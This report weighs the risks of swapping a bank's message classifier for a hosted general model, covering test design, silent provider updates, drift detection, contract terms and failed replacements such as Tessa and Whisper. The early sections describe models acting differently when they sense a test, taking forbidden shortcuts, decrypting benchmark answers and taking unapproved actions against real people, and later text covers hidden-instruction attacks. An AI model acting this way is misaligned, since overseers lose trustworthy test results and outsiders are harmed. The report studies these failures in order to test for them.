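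A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently in one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 addresses behaviour more directly. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that investigators used tools that read the model's internal states during simulated situations. They linked a sense of being tested to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. Forkast reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research found signs of awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether the awareness made Mythos behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because nobody can correct the test results without knowing the direction of the effect.

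Other evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a programming task to tell models that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models at OpenAI and found that all of them did worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did change the results, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions.

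Good behaviour in a pre-launch test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and bad behaviour may be too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

This probably matters much less for a message router. Most of these measurements come from long tasks in which a model makes a series of decisions, often with tools. A router gets one message and the same instructions each time, so a real message reused as a test gives the model almost no sign that it is being tested. Live routing may also look like a test. Li and colleagues dropped a question from an earlier benchmark because it assumed that real requests always come from people, so it mislabelled automated work, such as sorting email, as a test.

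The risk is greater with messages the bank writes itself, such as the injection tests. A made-up customer called "Test User 14" is easy to spot. The bank should base these messages on real ones and send them through the same software and instructions as live messages. It should also compare the test results with those from shadow running on live messages. If the model does clearly worse on live fraud reports than on test ones, that is a problem whatever the cause, though the most likely explanation is that the test messages were unrepresentative.

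### What restrictions remove from the test plan

The bank can shorten the list of tests by taking abilities away.

| Restriction | What it rules out | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Software accepts only the ten queue names | Invented details and advice | Wrong queues caused by hidden instructions, names or dialect |
| No tools | Opening records, sending replies, reaching the internet | What later software does with the model's answer |
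| Filter on incoming messages | Some known attacks | Attacks the filter misses, and genuine messages it blocks |

Software has to enforce the first restriction, because instructions alone did not keep Claude Sonnet 4.6 to its list of labels. The restriction also means that the bank loses the summaries.

Removing tools is the most reliable of the three. In July 2026 a model being tested by the UK institute, AISI, proposed a malicious change to a real software project. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off their usual filters, and it stresses that the public doesn't get models in that form. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the institute's finding that in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, a model took unapproved action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Claude Mythos 5. Tools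 can also spoil a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. A router with no internet access can do neither, so the bank doesn't have to estimate how often it would try.

But a queue name can trigger an action even when the model has no tools. If the bank's software freezes a card whenever a message goes to the fraud team, a hidden instruction that gets a message sent there can freeze a card.

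Filters are the weakest restriction. In the résumé study, general-purpose detectors did poorly because a short insertion is hard to find in a long document, and Zhang and colleagues had to build their own. Customers who report fraud to a bank often paste in the scammer's message, which may be full of instructions. A filter that blocks messages containing instructions could block these reports, which the bank most needs to read.

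### Whether a restricted model still needs these tests

Suppose the bank restricts the general model's output to the ten queue names and removes all its tools. A manager could reasonably argue that the model can now fail only as the classifier did, by picking the wrong queue, and that the test on labelled messages already counts those errors whatever their cause. It may also seem unfair to test the model for hidden instructions or dialect bias when nobody tested the classifier for them.

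This argument relies on labelled messages from before the model was replaced. Customers had no reason to write instructions to a classifier that couldn't follow them, so the old messages contain almost none, and a model that obeyed every instruction could still score 94.5%. People may start trying once they learn that a language model reads their messages. Messages in a particular dialect, by contrast, may already be in the test set, but the overall score can hide a drop in accuracy on a small group, as it did with fraud reports. The human labels may also share the model's bias, and then the error wouldn't show up at all.

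The restricted model therefore does not need the tests for invented details and advice, apart from a check that the software rejects anything other than a queue name. It still needs the tests for hidden instructions and for names and dialects. At the price Rodrigues and Vas paid for Claude Haiku, running these tests on 300 altered messages and 300 matched pairs, ten times each, would cost a little over $2. Most of the expense is the time people spend writing realistic messages.

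## Changes the provider makes after approval

These tests describe the general model as it was when the bank ran them. The old classifier runs on the bank's computers and changes only when staff change it. A hosted general model runs on the provider's computers, and the bank reaches it by sending a message and a model name. The provider can change the model behind that name without any change to the bank's code.

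In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how well test results on hosted models hold up over time. In September 2025, Facchini had four models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn another from the service Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but only about four-fifths as strongly as before.

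### What a pinned version prevents

A *pinned version* is a fixed, named version of a hosted model that the provider undertakes not to alter, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The shorter name gpt-5 is an *alias*, and the provider decides which version it leads to. Pinning prevents only some of the changes that can affect a customer:

| Change | Example | Does pinning prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| New version behind the same name | DeepSeek moved the name deepseek-chat through ten releases in nineteen months | Yes |
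| New instructions or safety filters | Altered instructions reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok three times in 2025 | Not necessarily |
| Compressed weights | A host stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money | Only if the provider's promise covers precision |
| Serving faults | Software sends requests to wrongly configured servers | No |
| Retirement | OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 | No, though the provider usually gives notice |

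Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documents of nine providers. All nine offer versioned names, but only five document a way to pin a version, and only two publish a list of the versions their aliases currently point to. Anthropic warns that its aliases "update over time", and Google's auto-updated Gemini aliases point to the latest stable model. Anthropic's names since Claude 4.6 have no date but still refer to fixed versions, so an undated name is not always an alias.

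Even with a pinned version, the customer has to trust the provider. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets outsiders check whether the model answering them is the one in its published safety tests. Replicate, which hosts other companies' models, comes closest by labeling each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, so the code changes if the deployment does. Of the seven hosts in the study, only Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

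Providers differ in how much notice they give before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but warns that preview models may get as little as two weeks. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months later. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI's schedule lists no such reason for these two. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure service, sets a generally available model's earliest retirement date at one year after launch and promises at least 60 days' notice.

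The retirement date can also depend on where the customer buys the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed it until 10 September. Facchini found that no provider in the study promised twelve months' notice, and that providers gave less notice than they had promised in both cases that could be checked.

### GPT-4's changing answers in 2023

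*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to this problem. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. When asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The share of programming answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study showed changed behaviour rather than lost ability. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They found that the March version usually guessed "prime" and the June version usually guessed "not prime". In the programming test, the June version often added formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running but did not make the code wrong.

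Chen and colleagues later used equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and the fall was smaller, from 84% to 51%. The objection therefore explains much, but probably not all, of the original result. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, also point out that the study compared two openly different versions. The study showed that updates can change a model's answers a great deal, but it did not show a provider altering a pinned version.

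The distinction between behaviour and ability matters less to the bank. If a new version puts formatting marks around each queue name, the router's software may reject every answer, even though the model is as capable as before.

### Faults and withdrawn updates since 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. It said that its usual tests and a trial with users had looked good. It also said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that no launch test specifically measured flattery. A customer's regression suite has the same weakness, because it finds only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for.

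Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes faults in how the company ran its Claude models. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, partly because the faults overlapped and affected different customers at different times.

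Pinning would not have protected customers from these faults, and a small test could easily have missed them. If every request was equally likely to go to a wrong server, a test of 20 requests would have had a 97% chance of including at least one misrouted request in the worst hour, but only a 15% chance at the original rate. Even then, a misrouted request did not always get a bad answer.

In 2026 Anthropic had a different problem with Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

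- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the assistant faster. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained.
- On 26 March it changed the software to discard old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away. A bug made the software discard reasoning on every later turn too, so the assistant seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal tests had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

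The three problems did not affect the service that lets customers call the model directly. A bank that used this service with its own instructions would have avoided them, but a bank that had bought a finished assistant could have received a worse product even if it had pinned the model.

### What happens when only the model name changes

When providers withdraw models, most developers in Kim's collection only change the model's name in their code. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested how that affects individual answers. Successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama received the same instructions and rated how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3. Human ratings served as the correct answers.

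They counted negative flips. Their text describes some of the resulting percentages as shares of the earlier model's correct ratings, but the accuracy figures show that they are shares of all ratings. The last column below converts them:

| Change, with the simpler instructions | Lost, as a share of all ratings | Lost, as a share of the earlier model's correct ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 6.7% | About 29% |
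| Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3 | 21.8% | About 56% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 28.0% | About 48% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% | About 5% |

Llama 3.1 was right about 15 percentage points more often than Llama 3, but it got wrong more than a quarter of the questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly. Moving back to Llama 3 lost even more correct answers, which Yu and colleagues treat as a warning against using older models to save money. However, moving to a less accurate model always loses more correct answers than it gains. A bank that returns to a version it has already validated at least knows how that version performs.

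The effect of an update also depends on the instructions given to the model. A second set of instructions had the model answer several questions about each passage before rating it. With these, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini lost only 11.5% of all ratings, and overall accuracy rose. A bank therefore can't rely on another customer's experience of the same update.

The study used small or cheap models and one kind of task, so its rates may not apply to routing messages. It also reports only overall scores for its repeated runs, so some of the 2.3% for Gemini may be random variation.

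### Testing whether the answers have changed

When the provider announces nothing, the bank can use a *two-sample test* to check whether the model's answers still follow the same pattern as before:

1. When the bank approves the model, it sends a fixed set of prompts several times each and saves the answers and settings.
2. Later, it sends the same prompts with the same settings and collects a new sample.
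3. It calculates a distance between the old and new answers.
4. It mixes the two samples, splits them at random into two new groups and calculates the distance again. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times.
5. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the real one. If it falls below a limit chosen in advance, the test raises an alarm.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a distance called the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

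MMD = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

Here k measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same character or token. If the model has not changed, old and new answers are as similar to each other as they are to answers in their own group, so the result is close to zero.

For the router, k can be 1 if two answers name the same queue and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model used to send an ambiguous message to the fraud queue 90% of the time and to the cards queue 10% of the time, but now sends it to each half the time. Two old answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two new answers match with probability 0.50, as do an old and a new answer. The distance is 0.82 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32.

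Gao and colleagues first tried the method on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the test detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time in the median case. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test was much less likely to detect a mild loss of numerical precision. They then audited 31 services through which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, using a false alarm rate of 1%. Each audit cost a dollar or less. The answers from 11 of the services differed from those of Meta's published weights.

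A detected difference does not mean the model has got worse. On programming problems, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy.

### Cheaper tests and what they miss

Model Equality Testing is affordable for an occasional audit but expensive to run all the time. *Log Probability Tracking* sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back, and records the probabilities the model gives to its most likely tokens. It then averages the absolute change in each token's log probability:

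S = (1/n) × Σ |new averageᵢ − old averageᵢ|

Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly sampling with their method would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. Their method was also better at detecting small changes. They monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in the 19 OpenAI services. The providers they contacted did not confirm or explain the changes, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The method also requires a service to return probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach did so.

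Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts on which the model is almost evenly divided between two first words at temperature zero, because even a tiny change to the model can tip it towards one of them. In 23 days they found eight lasting changes among 53 services. Together AI's public change log confirms one of these, in which the company redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different, larger model.

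The researchers' published error formula shows why a few answers to one prompt aren't enough to tell whether a model has changed. If an unchanged model is equally likely to give either of two words, it gives the same word three times in a row 25% of the time, which looks like a change. With ten answers, this happens only about 0.2% of the time. The researchers averaged results over up to five prompts and counted only changes that lasted at least four days, so they would have missed a short serving fault like Anthropic's worst hour.

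Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed a test for customers who buy model access through a reseller. The test prompts the model to make simple choices, such as picking a number from a list, and compares how often it picks each option with the frequencies in 1,000 stored answers per question. For four models they examined closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time.

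| Method | Cost | False alarms | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | $146 a year | 5% or 1% per test, as chosen | Small losses of precision |
| Log probability tracking | $0.14 a year | Unknown in live use | Services that hide probabilities; changes later in an answer |
| Evenly divided prompts | $2.20 a year | 25% for one prompt and three answers; fewer with more | Models with no such prompts or with hidden reasoning; changes later in an answer |
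| Simple choices | $0.003 to $0.048 per test of 250 requests | 5% per test, as chosen | Mainly tried on complete swaps, not small updates |

The yearly costs are based on hourly sampling at the prices of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes another method, which requires a local copy of the original model, so the bank could use it only with an open model.

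A 5% false alarm rate is too high for a test run daily, because the bank would get about 18 false alarms a year. At 0.1%, it would get roughly one every three years but would need more answers to detect the same change. Before investigating an alarm, the bank can repeat the test with new answers.

These tests can also miss the changes that matter most to the bank. A new safety filter that blocks messages describing threats would not affect the model's reply to the letter "x", but it could stop fraud reports from reaching the fraud team. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed regression set and on fresh cases, and counting how often the system chooses a different outcome, which for the bank is the share of messages that go to a different queue.

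This simpler check suits a router because each answer is only a queue name. At the price Rodrigues and Vas paid for Claude Haiku, running 500 regression cases once a day would cost about $46 a year. The bank can also save the results with the date and model name. Similarly, *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendation, logs each run to catch silent changes in the model it uses as a judge. The two-sample tests are more useful when a model writes free text, because they need no correct answers.

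### Which changes require new tests

A full revalidation here means repeating the comparison on labelled messages, resetting the cut-off for human review and testing any new abilities. Rerunning the regression suite is much quicker but checks less.

| Event | What the bank should do |
|---|---|
| An unexplained alarm that recurs | Rerun the regression suite |
| New filters, provider instructions, numerical precision or serving software | Rerun the suite, and revalidate fully if an important group of cases fails |
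| A serving fault | Rerun the suite after the repair, and recheck messages routed during the fault |
| A new model version, however small the change in its number | Revalidate fully |
| New tools or types of input that the bank cannot switch off | Revalidate fully |
| Notice of retirement | Revalidate the replacement fully before the shutdown date |

Full revalidation is justified even for a minor version, because a bank cannot know beforehand how many of its predecessor's correct ratings the new version will lose. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost few, so a bank revalidating it would probably have found nothing serious. The bank can run the regression suite first and skip the full comparison if the new version fails.

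*AI Assurance* (2026) warns that changing the model and its instructions at the same time carries the most risk, because nobody can tell which change caused a new error. The bank should first run the new model version with the old instructions. If it then rewrites the instructions, it needs to validate them with the new model, because customers will use the two together.

Abraham and Bucknall would have providers do more of this work. They propose that a large change in abilities should require a new evaluation, a measurable change in behaviour should require updated documentation, and any change to components such as filters or instructions should require disclosure. Their thresholds are only illustrations. Providers have no general duty to follow the scheme, so for now the bank has to ask for such terms in its contract.

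### What to put in the contract

Facchini argues that notice periods in documentation are weak evidence because the provider can edit them at any time. A contract should therefore include:

- **A pinned version.** Every response should name the version that produced it, and the service should return an error instead of quietly switching to another model.
- **Enough notice.** If collecting fraud reports, comparing the models and running the new one in shadow takes the bank four months, 60 days' notice is too short. The old version should stay available throughout.
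- **Notice of other changes.** The provider should announce changes to filters, hidden instructions, numerical precision and tools before they take effect, not just new models.
- **Permission to test.** Six of the nine providers in *Silent Updates* have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit it. The bank needs written permission to run its tests and share the results with auditors and regulators.
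- **Fault reports.** The provider should state when a fault began and ended and, where possible, which of the bank's requests it affected.

A small bank may not be able to negotiate all of this. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but this may cost more than a message router is worth. The bank could also run an open model itself and decide when to change it. Otherwise, it should keep the old classifier working so that it can switch back if the provider withdraws a model before the bank has validated its replacement.

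## Documented cases in which the replacement failed

The bank with the message router is hypothetical, and real organisations seldom publish what went wrong after the kind of switch it is considering. This section leaves out most of the famous chatbot failures because it covers only cases in which a general model replaced a narrow system that did the task, or was added to it, and a reliable source records harm, errors or a withdrawal.

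In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a general model. In August 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts that it had linked to a new voice bot, but the bot had taken over work from people, not from an older model. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update replaced an earlier general model, not a task-specific one.

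### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

The chatbot Tessa is a clear case of a failed replacement, and an unusual one because researchers had tested the original version in a randomised trial. A team from Washington University in St. Louis, Stanford and other universities built it to deliver Body Positive, a course of eight conversations for women at risk of an eating disorder. The original version asked questions and picked its replies from text the researchers had written. The company X2AI, later renamed Cass, supplied the software.

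*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) explains how the team checked the chatbot, Tessa. Every month for six months, they read its conversations, which eventually included 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. The reading took no more than 60 hours in total. They found that scripted replies could also go badly wrong. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated the user on the hard work. The team replaced the praise with neutral thanks and turned off parts of the company's software that the course did not need.

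The trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), randomly assigned 700 high-risk women to Tessa or a waiting list. Their average age was 21, according to MDedge. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen more in the Tessa group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The Tessa group also had about twice the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). Tessa made no difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women had absorbed the ideal of thinness, and an improvement in overall symptoms at three months was no longer significant at six. This is decent evidence of a small benefit, but the trial did not test whether Tessa was better than other kinds of help.

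*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* objects that even this version was not truly rule-based, because an algorithm judged the tone of users' comments. But the algorithm only helped to choose among prewritten replies, so the researchers could read everything Tessa was able to send until a later change made that impossible.

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, put the chatbot Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year Cass added a feature that let Tessa write new answers to users' questions. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), NEDA did not pay for the service and thought it was still offering the original closed system.

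The problem became public in May 2023, just after news that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa went on to suggest losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than the body uses. NEDA initially dismissed Maxwell's claims, but took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after receiving screenshots.

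NEDA and Cass disagree about much of what happened, and both changed their explanations within days. TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* has the early versions, and Michigan Public has most of the later ones:

| | NEDA's account | Cass's account |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for the generative feature | Cass never told NEDA, which would have refused | The contract covered it |
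| October 2022 complaint about advice to eat "healthy" snacks | NEDA passed on the screenshots | The text was scripted, not generated |
| Another bad answer in early 2023 | NEDA's chief executive did not know which incident Cass meant | NEDA reported a generated answer, and Cass dealt with it immediately |
| The weight-loss advice in May 2023 | At first "bad actors" had tricked Tessa; later, Cass had changed it without approval | At first a mystery in "a closed system"; later, Cass confirmed that Tessa had a generative feature |

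The researchers deny writing the snack advice. Without seeing the contract, outsiders cannot determine whether Cass had permission to make the change, but NEDA evidently had no test that would have revealed it.

NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told VentureBeat (*eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*) that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 recent messages were off-message, and that NEDA had seen nothing like it among 5,289 earlier users. At that rate, a reviewer who read 100 random messages would have had about a 10% chance of finding an off-message one. But Chan and colleagues had read about 105,000 of Tessa's replies during development, and a review of that size would have found about 100 at the same rate. The rate in ordinary use was probably lower, because many people that weekend were deliberately asking about weight loss.

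A much simpler test would have caught the change on the first day. A program could have compared every reply with the list of approved replies and raised an alarm if any did not match. Nobody would have had to judge the content or know that Cass had changed anything.

If NEDA had known about the feature and wanted to keep it, it would have needed people who understand eating disorders to test it with the questions users were likely to ask. A general safety filter would probably have let the weight-loss advice through. The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) notes that the same advice might be safe for somebody with a medical reason to lose weight. It was dangerous because of who was reading it. Cass's chief executive said the answers came from authoritative sources and carried disclaimers, but neither safeguard addresses whether the advice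 is safe for the person reading it.

Thompson said Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content. Two years later, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues were still testing a rule-based chatbot for people with eating disorders (*The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, 2025).

### Whisper's invented sentences

Whisper, OpenAI's general-purpose speech recogniser, is a less certain case. It covers 99 languages, and Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, finds that it is still the one most developers use, although newer rivals are more accurate in the languages they cover. Part of Whisper is a language model that produces text to fit the sound. When a recording contains little speech, this part tends to produce fluent text anyway.

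Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often Whisper invented text when transcribing 13,140 short recordings from interviews with 437 people. Some had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury. The researchers transcribed the recordings in April 2023 and again in May, because invented text usually differed between runs. They looked for recordings whose two transcripts disagreed and contained more words than the person had spoken, then checked these by hand.

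Researchers confirmed that Whisper invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4% of those tested. This is probably an undercount, since the method compared two transcripts of each recording and missed anything Whisper invented identically in both. About 38% of the transcripts with inventions contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false claim of authority. In one, Whisper continued a sentence about a boy and an umbrella by adding that the boy killed several people. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings of speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of the others, and longer pauses seem to explain part of the difference.

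Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and none invented anything comparable. The researchers had chosen these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the other services might still invent text on different recordings. But a company that had moved from one of these services to Whisper would have encountered a new kind of error, and an average accuracy score could easily have hidden it.

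When the researchers repeated the test in December 2023, Whisper invented text for only 12 of the 187 audio segments. It had done so for at least 125 of them in both earlier runs, so the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

Burke and Schellmann (2024) report in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a transcription tool that Nabla built on Whisper, although OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". Nabla had adapted the tool to medical language and required clinicians to approve each note. But the tool erased the original audio, so clinicians could not check a doubtful sentence against the recording. Nobody has published an error rate for medical visits transcribed with this tool, and the 1.4% rate from research interviews should not be applied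 to them.

The medical use is also the weakest evidence for calling this a substitution, because a tool like Nabla's mostly takes over note-writing from clinicians, and there may have been no older model to compare it with. Koenecke and colleagues show what could go wrong when an organisation replaces its recogniser with Whisper, but they did not follow an organisation that had done so.

Later versions of Whisper and rival systems still invent text. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) found that Whisper large-v3 invented text on 87% of recordings without speech, compared with 73% for the small version, so a larger model is not necessarily safer. Settings also make a difference. In *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025), Whisper added nothing after the end of the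 recordings once the researchers used newer options from OpenAI.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, had people check transcripts from seven speech recognisers, four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models. All seven invented text, in 21% to 44% of the transcripts. These rates are far higher than in normal use because the researchers picked recordings on which the recognisers disagreed most. Still, Whisper large-v3 did better than all three Nvidia models (24% against 30% to 34%). Koenecke and colleagues' view that the problem was specific to OpenAI no longer holds. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) also found that three other recent recognisers produced text for 25% to 29% of noise-only files.

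Developers can reduce the problem by training a recogniser on recordings without speech, but it may then stop transcribing real speech. Zolkepli avoided this by also training on computer-generated speech that contains the phrases Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching":

| Version | Wrote words on silent clips | Recovered such phrases when the clip contained them |
|---|---|---|
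| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% (26 of 42) | 69.8% |
| Malay version trained with non-speech audio | 16.7% (7 of 42) | 41.1% |
| Zolkepli's best version | 2.4% (1 of 42) | 82.7% |

Even the best version produced words for 47.8% of real recordings with no voice in them. An organisation replacing its recogniser should therefore test both the old and new ones on silence, background noise, speech with long pauses, and real examples of the stock phrases. The usual accuracy measure, the share of words a recogniser gets wrong, is not enough, because Barański and colleagues found invented text in transcripts where that share was as low as 6.25%.

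Replacing a speech recogniser with a general model that accepts audio raises a similar problem. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) compared GPT-4o with dedicated recognisers on people with dysarthria, a condition that slurs speech. In mild cases, GPT-4o got 0.9% of words wrong, compared with 1.6% for Whisper. In severe cases, it got 60% wrong, compared with 53% for Whisper and 52% for AssemblyAI. A clinic that tested only patients with mild dysarthria would have picked GPT-4o over Whisper, even though GPT-4o made more errors in severe cases.

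### Voice assistants, translation and customer service

Voice assistants are clearer examples of substitution, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Amazon's old Alexa matched spoken commands to fixed functions. In March 2025 Amazon began giving early users Alexa+, a version rebuilt on language models. Kevin Roose, who tested it that year for The New York Times, found that it ignored a request to cancel an alarm, a task the old Alexa had handled many times.

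The complaint was still being made in November 2026. In *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (mobiFlip, 2026), a German reviewer describes switching Alexa+ off after an exasperating week, having used the old Alexa for years to control lights, timers, alarms and the radio. Two people's experiences cannot show how often commands fail, and Amazon has kept changing the product. *Alexa+ just got a major free update* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that a July update expanded its control of home devices.

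In October 2026 Amazon disabled Alexa voice control of the wired audio input on several older speakers. Keverenge (2026), in *Amazon is taking away this Alexa feature from Echo speakers*, does not connect this change with the language model, so it does not belong in this record of failed replacements.

The right test for an assistant is a regression suite built from real user requests. Amazon could take the few hundred most common commands, run each one many times on both versions, and require the new version to be almost perfect on alarms and timers. An overall quality score would be misleading, because an assistant that can now plan a holiday could score higher while failing to stop an alarm.

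Google moved more slowly with its own assistant. Android users could switch from Google Assistant to Gemini from February 2024, but Gemini could not yet run the routines (saved sequences of actions) they had set up. In December 2025 Google postponed the full replacement on phones into 2026. The delay gave Google more time to restore missing functions while the old assistant still worked.

Google Translate is a milder case. Google added Gemini to it in late 2025, after years of using models trained only to translate. In February 2026 users reported that when a text contained a question and an instruction to answer it, the new mode sometimes answered the question instead of translating it. The evidence comes from users' own experiments, and there is no sign that anyone was harmed. Giving both systems the same text with hidden instructions would very likely have exposed the problem.

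The parcel company DPD is a probable case. It had used some form of AI in its customer service chat for several years. In January 2024, after a system update, the chatbot swore at a customer and wrote a poem about how useless it was. DPD blamed the update and switched off the AI part of the chat. It did not explain what the update had changed, but the behaviour looks very much like that of a newly added language model. Testers would probably have found the problem within minutes by asking the chatbot for things outside its job.

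### A replacement that went well

Instacart's new search system is the best-documented success. It offers rewritten queries for far more of the company's search traffic, and Instacart reports that shoppers scrolled 6% less to find what they wanted and that complaints about poor results for rare searches fell by half. These are the company's own figures, but they measure effects on real customers, which few published comparisons do.

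Instacart risked less than the bank does, because its old system had offered no rewritten query for half of the search traffic. On those searches, the language model could not replace a working rewrite with a worse one. Instacart does not report how many of the searches that the old system handled well got worse. *RAGFlip* found that a search method can be much better overall and still fail on some queries that its predecessor handled well.

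Aidoc's replacement of its rib-fracture software also seems to have gone reasonably well, judging by how the old and new versions performed on the same scans. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) describes a promising tool for doctors who see patients online, but the tool took over note-writing from the doctors themselves, so the paper does not show that a general model can safely replace a narrow one.

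### Why so few cases are on record

Companies have little reason to publicize a failed replacement. If a bank finds in testing that a general model misses fraud reports, it will probably keep its old classifier and tell nobody, although that result would be more useful to other banks than most of the failures that reach the news. A company that finds the problem after launch may switch back without reporting it.

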